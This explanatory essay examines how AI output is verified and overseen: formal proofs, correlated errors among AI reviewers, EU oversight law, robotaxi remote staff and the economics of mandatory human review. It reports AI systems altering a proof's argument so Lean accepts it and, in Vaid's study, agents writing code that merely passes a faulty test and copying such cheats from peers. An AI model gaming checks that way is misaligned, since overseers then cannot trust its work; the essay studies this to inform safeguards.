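An AI translating a written proof into Lean may also change the argument to get the kernel to accept it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to use the written argument, though not to a reader who only wants to know whether the formal theorem is true.

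Verifying software also requires deciding what to prove. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote formal proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Programmers already had tests that fed these libraries huge numbers of varied inputs to check for crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project automatically converted the tests into formal statements, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a crash. The proofs total about 180 million lines, and Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs in the process.

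People therefore didn't have to write a new statement for each library. But the guarantee covers only 239 test programs running on a mathematical model of a chip and an operating system, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains. It also concerns only crashes, so the billing page that overcharged ten thousand customers without crashing could have passed such a check. A firm could ask for a proof that every bill is correct, but it would first have to write down all its rules on discounts, refunds and taxes.

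A proof also gives no assurance about anything it doesn't cover. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a formally verified compression program and finding a memory error in the Lean software that ran it.

People aren't especially reliable at writing down what they want, either. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three AI systems to audit 161 formal descriptions of what small programs should do, and found arguable errors in 80 that the people who built the set had accepted. AI can help with this part of checking too, by pointing out where a description probably doesn't match its purpose. Someone still has to decide which reading is right, but answering a precise question takes much less time than searching for the problem.

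### Whether AI reviewers make the same mistakes

Most work can't be checked mechanically, the way a proof assistant's kernel checks a proof. A legal opinion, for example, has to go to a reviewer who can also make mistakes. If the reviewer is another AI, its value depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the opinion.

Multiple-choice tests are a simple way to measure how often AI models make the same mistakes. If a question has three wrong options and two models pick among them at random, they will choose the same one a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that when both models in a pair were wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

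More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, which suggests that the problem could get worse as AI improves. But some tests have errors in their answer keys, which may explain part of this agreement. The best models would all be marked wrong on such a question for giving the same correct answer.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared mistakes can weaken a panel of reviewers. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority would be right more than 99% of the time. In the test, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time.

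For 98.4% of the questions, however, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer. A checker that could always recognize that answer would add about eight points to the best model's score. This is roughly how much an independent reviewer could contribute, although few lawyers could recognize the right answer every time.

Asking a model how sure it is may not help much. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a small study with 46 difficult science questions, all four models got six of the questions wrong, and they tended to give their shared wrong answers consistently. A firm that sent only the uncertain answers to a person would miss many of these errors.

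All of this evidence is about models answering the same question, but reviewing is a different task. A student who gets a sum wrong may still notice the mistake in someone else's working. Direct evidence on AI reviewers is mixed. Category Labs, a blockchain software company, reports that a formal proof exposed a fault that an ordinary review by Claude had missed. But an experiment on cheating shows that an AI reviewer can also be excellent at finding problems in work by its own model.

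### Cheating that spreads after reviewers catch it

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests wrongly failed correct code. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the faulty test. The instructions forbade agents to write code designed only to pass the test.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. When they could see that an automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated. Fewer agents copied the same cheat when it was labeled as rejected, but most still did.

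Vaid then replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer used the same model as the workers, but it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. This doesn't contradict the evidence on shared mistakes. The agents had broken a rule that the reviewer also knew, so it could recognize the problem when it looked. It would have had more trouble with code that both of them believed was right. (The count also doesn't show how often the reviewer would reject honest work.)

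Even with this nearly perfect reviewer, 59 of the 172 agents who later saw the cheat in the shared record went on to cheat, although it was almost always labelled as rejected. Economic models usually treat each piece of work as a separate item that a reviewer passes or stops. When agents learn from each other's work, a firm also has to keep them from copying rejected work.

This kind of spreading makes it riskier to check only a sample. In networks of 256 agents, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. A firm that checked a random sample only in the first round would have badly underestimated how much cheating followed. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others, so cheating was not independent across agents even though each worked on its own copy of the problem.

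The results don't imply that teams of agents must behave this way. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating in the networks stayed at 12% instead of rising to 30%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and when the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The study still suggests some inexpensive protections, such as hidden tests that work must pass before anyone labels it accepted.

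### Checking that still takes human time

When people must still confirm each result, AI can quickly produce more than they can handle. By May 2026, an Anthropic model had identified over 23,000 possible security flaws in open-source software, according to Slashdot's *Mythos Detected 23,000 Vulnerabilities Across 1,000 OSS Projects*. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them, or about 8%, and confirmed 1,726. In November, such firms were still sorting the findings before they reached the programmers responsible for the software, according to a public dashboard from Anthropic (2026).

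This looks much like the shortage that Catalini and colleagues predict. However, 91% of the reviewed findings were real. If the same were true of the rest, programmers could start on them without waiting for confirmation and waste little time on false alarms. But the firms may have reviewed the most convincing findings first. Checking a random sample of the others would be an easy way to find out whether the rate holds for them too.

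For the economic models, it matters most whether human checking time has to grow with the amount of work AI does.

| What needs checking | Who or what checks it now | Does human time grow with the volume of AI's work? |
|---|---|---|
| The steps of a formal proof | Programs | No |
| Whether a formal statement is the intended one | Mostly people, with some help from AI | Only with the number of new statements |
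| Whether software can crash | Programs, where a formal proof exists | Hardly at all |
| Mammograms in the Swedish trial | AI and at least one radiologist | Yes, at a little over half the former rate |
| Security flaws found by Anthropic's AI | Outside security firms | Yes |
| Whether a product or plan serves its purpose | People, often with AI | Usually, unless people check only a sample |

In the first three rows, an hour of human checking can cover more and more work. Carefully checking one statement was enough for a proof of 17 million lines, and would have been enough for one ten times as long. A model that limits each person to checking a fixed number of tasks a year doesn't fit this kind of work, because the tasks themselves can grow.

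However, formal proof covers only a small part of what an economy produces. AI is making it easier to extend, and Lean's website describes Tau Ceti, a mathematics library in which AI writes and reviews the code, the kernel checks the proofs, and people choose what to add. But nobody knows how to state formally what makes a ten-year investment plan good. For work like that, an AI reviewer can check the arithmetic and question the assumptions, but its review can't provide the certainty of a kernel's check.

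## Rules and liability that keep a person involved

A bank or hospital may have to employ human reviewers even after AI has become better at the job, because a law, an insurer or a customer requires it. The effect on an economic model depends on how much human time the requirement takes. Some rules require a person for every decision, while others only require that someone be able to step in.

### What European law requires

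The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" uses of AI, such as those in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires companies that build such systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

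Companies that use these systems have different duties from those that build them. Users must assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee the system, according to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* calls the division of responsibility for automation bias asymmetric. The builder must make it possible for reviewers to be aware of the bias, but the reviewers usually work for a different organization, which decides how many cases they must review per hour.

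Article 14 requires people to approve individual outputs only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a photograph. Two competent people must each confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Governments can waive this requirement for policing and border control if they consider it disproportionate. For other uses, oversight has to suit the risk. A company that ranks a million job applications could perhaps comply with a small team that monitors the system and can stop it, without having to double the team if the number of applications doubled.

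None of this applies yet. The duties for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027, National Law Review reports. The duties for AI inside products such as medical devices now start on 2 August 2028. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before they had to comply.

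Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, a guide from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists three exceptions: the person expressly consents, a contract makes the automated decision necessary, or a law authorizes it. Even then the company needs safeguards, which may include a right to have a human step in.

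These exceptions greatly reduce the hours of human review required. Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications a year and a proper review takes half an hour. Reviewing all of them would take 50,000 hours. If the lender qualifies for an exception and 1% of applicants ask for human review, the reviews would take 500 hours.

A lender can also avoid Article 22 by having a person make the decision with help from software, but regulators don't accept routine approval of the software's output. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's regulator, the AEPD, says that review must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Thomas Helbing's legal commentary, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, adds that the reviewer must actually use that authority.

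### What liability adds

Liability can keep a person involved even when no rule requires one. Suppose an AI makes a mistake in one job out of 10,000, and each mistake costs the firm $1 million in damages, or $100 per job on average. A reviewer who costs $50 per job and catches 60% of the mistakes prevents $60 in damages per job, so the firm employs one. If the AI improves to one mistake in 20,000 jobs, the reviewer prevents only $30 in damages per job, and the firm would rather pay the damages.

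The firm might still keep the reviewer if a court would treat unreviewed work as negligent. If damages double when nobody has checked the work, the average loss is $100 per job without a reviewer and $20 with one. The reviewer is then worth $80, and stays worth the wage until the AI makes fewer than about one mistake in 32,000 jobs. An insurer that charged more for unreviewed work would have much the same effect. (These numbers are invented.)

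Liability usually protects the reviewer's job only for a while, because better AI reduces the damages that a reviewer could prevent. A law that requires a reviewer does not lapse as AI improves. If only some customers insist on a human reviewer, they can pay for one while everyone else buys the cheaper unreviewed service.

A company can be liable for code that no employee has read or for a car that nobody is driving. California now lets police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and China's transport ministry requires operators of self-driving taxis to carry liability insurance.

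### Robotaxis, from safety driver to remote help

California has removed the human driver from self-driving cars in steps. In 2014 the state issued rules that let companies test the cars on public roads with a test driver inside. In April 2018 it allowed testing and commercial service with no driver inside, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Driverless test cars still needed a communication link to a remote operator.

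California's latest rules, adopted in April 2026, make the sequence compulsory. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test ordinary cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. Heavy trucks, which the state had previously barred, need 500,000 miles at each stage. The rules also set licensing and training standards for remote staff.

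California's 2026 rules also let regulators order a company to put a test driver in its driverless cars under certain conditions, instead of revoking its permits. The state revoked the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet in October 2023 and Cruise was accused of misrepresenting the crash.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, describes what its remote agents do in *Advice, not control* (2026). They give advice when a car's software requests it in an uncertain situation, and the software can reject that advice. They don't watch the cars continuously. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The cars gave 400,000 rides a week, so agents' working time averaged about 1.8 minutes per ride.

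The ratio of 43 to 1 somewhat overstates how many cars each agent handles, because many of the cars are parked or charging at any moment. Waymo's cars drove four million miles a week. If they averaged 20 miles an hour, about 1,200 were moving at a time, or 17 for each agent. The table also uses an assumed cost of $30 an hour for a safety driver or agent.

| Arrangement | Vehicles per person on duty | Cost of supervision per vehicle-hour |
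|---|---|---|
| Safety driver in the car | 1 | $30 |
| Remote supervision under China's 2023 guidelines | at most 3 | at least $10 |
| Waymo, counting only moving cars | about 17 | $1.76 |
| Waymo, counting the whole fleet | about 43 | $0.70 |

The Chinese figure comes from the Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), which let operators of fully autonomous taxis replace the safety officer on board with remote ones if the city government agrees. A company with 3,000 taxis on the road would need 1,000 remote officers on duty, however rarely the taxis needed help. Waymo can have each agent cover more cars as the cars improve. By June its fleet had grown to 3,500, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026). With the same 70 agents on duty, each would have covered 50 cars, though Waymo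 may well have hired more.

A company has to staff for the hours when many cars need help at once, not just for the average hour. Wong, in *China’s robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*, describes a remote operator in Beijing who spent hours checking on cars and calling passengers after a hailstorm made the vehicles pull over. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped in the road. One agent for every 43 cars may be far too few at such times.

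Outsiders can't tell how much self-driving cars depend on remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that all seven American companies the office asked refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. It also describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. A person who steps in only when the car requests help can therefore cause a mistake as well as prevent one, and can't help when the car makes a mistake it doesn't detect.

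Remote supervision is only part of the remaining labor, since people still have to clean, repair and retrieve the cars. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) reports a modeling study in which robotaxis cut frontline taxi jobs by 57% to 76%. That would leave 24% to 43% of the jobs, most of which needn't involve overseeing AI.

### An hour of review in every job

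In a model, a rule of this kind is a required human input per unit of output. If each job needs h hours of review, H hours are available and AI can do X jobs, then output is the smaller of X and H/h. The elasticity of substitution between review and AI work is zero, because the law doesn't accept any amount of extra AI work in place of the missing hour. With competition, the price of a job is

p = c + w × h

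where c is the AI's cost and w is the reviewer's hourly wage.

Suppose the law requires one hour of review for each job, at $50 an hour. There are 1,000 possible jobs a year, and the amounts customers would pay for them are spread evenly between $0 and $200. The last column shows the rule's cost to society, which is the cost of the reviewers' time plus the value lost on jobs that customers no longer buy. It leaves out any benefit from reviewers catching mistakes.

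| AI's cost per job | Price with review | Jobs done without review | Jobs done with review | Yearly cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $150 | 500 | 250 | $18,750 |
| $10 | $60 | 950 | 700 | $41,250 |
| $1 | $51 | 995 | 745 | $43,500 |
| $0 | $50 | 1,000 | 750 | $43,750 |

Each job needs an hour of human review, which costs $50, so the price can't fall below $50 even when the AI is free. At first the AI costs $100 and the review adds half to the price. Once the AI costs $1, the review raises the price from $1 to $51. The total cost of the rule more than doubles because cheaper AI makes many more jobs worth doing, and each one needs a review.

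In the table, firms can hire as many reviewers as they want at $50. If only 500 hours of qualified review were available, firms could do at most 500 jobs a year, and customers would bid the price up to $100. If AI were free, the reviewers would receive the full $100, because the law would have made their work the weak link that limits output.

Safety can justify the rule if an hour of review prevents more than $50 of damage to people who aren't party to the sale, even though customers wouldn't pay for the review. As AI makes fewer mistakes, that benefit will probably shrink while the cost in the table grows.

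### Wages, responsibility and review in name only

Requiring a person in every job can raise pay, as in the models of Ide and Talamàs and Garicano, but it is an expensive way to do so. With free AI, the reviewers in the example earn $37,500 and the rule costs $43,750. A tax that gave them the same income without the work might cost less. But if they would otherwise be unemployed and would gain nothing from the free time, society loses only the $6,250 of value from the missing jobs. People who value work for its own sake might consider that cheap.

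The argument from responsibility for keeping a person involved is stronger for a loan or a job application than for a taxi ride. A rejected applicant may want to tell a person who can change the outcome about something the form didn't ask. This benefit doesn't depend on the reviewer being more accurate than the AI. But it supports a right to human review on request, which takes far fewer hours of work than reviewing every case.

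The argument from wages also fails if review becomes a formality. Suppose the law requires a person's approval but doesn't specify how long the review must take. A reviewer who approves 600 jobs an hour costs about 8 cents per job, so the $50 floor disappears without any change in the law. Competition pushes firms toward this, because those whose reviewers read carefully have to charge more.

Regulators will find this hard to detect. Legiscope, a compliance company, suggests asking whether the reviewer makes an independent assessment and overturns results in non-trivial cases. But a low number of overturned results, like a low number of corrections to AI agents, can mean either that the AI is good or that the review is careless. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily cover the AI Act's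 oversight requirement. Inspectors could test reviewers with secretly planted mistakes, which Yin and colleagues proposed as a basis for paying them.

Even a conscientious reviewer may lose the ability to do the job. Catalini and colleagues worried about juniors who never learn it, and the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* extends the argument to experts. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them may stop noticing when an important clause is missing. The mechanism is plausible, but the essay doesn't measure this loss of skill. Its main evidence, from flight simulators, shows excessive trust, which can affect even pilots whose skills are intact. The pilots made errors about 55% of the time in situations where they could have caught the automation's mistake by checking.

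The essay recommends that reviewers regularly practice without AI, just as pilots have to practice flying without autopilot. This would add to the cost of the rule. If reviewers spent a tenth of their paid time practicing, an hour of review would cost about $56 instead of $50.

### How long such requirements last

There is little evidence on how long rules keep a person involved, and the cases point in different directions. In California, four years passed between the rules that required a test driver and those that allowed cars without one. Tesla moved faster in Texas, which The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* describes as having no permit system comparable to Nevada's. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) reports that Tesla began removing human monitors from its Austin cars in January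 2026, seven months after the service opened. Over two weeks that August, none of the 170 rides recorded by a volunteer tracking site had a monitor, according to Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. Nevada, by contrast, approved 10 of the 5,000 vehicles Tesla asked for.

A company that can choose between states will tend to expand where it needs the fewest staff, which puts pressure on stricter states. But regulation can also tighten. Senator Edward J. Markey's office has announced a bill that would set national standards for remote staff and make companies report on their work.

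The robotaxi example does not apply to every kind of oversight. The safety driver was a temporary condition of testing, and regulators could use crash counts to decide when to drop it. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, protects a right, and accident statistics could not show that people no longer need it. The GDPR has applied since 2018, and a 1995 EU directive already contained a similar right, so this requirement has outlasted several generations of software. It has probably lasted partly because its exceptions let companies automate many decisions while keeping only a few people to hear complaints.
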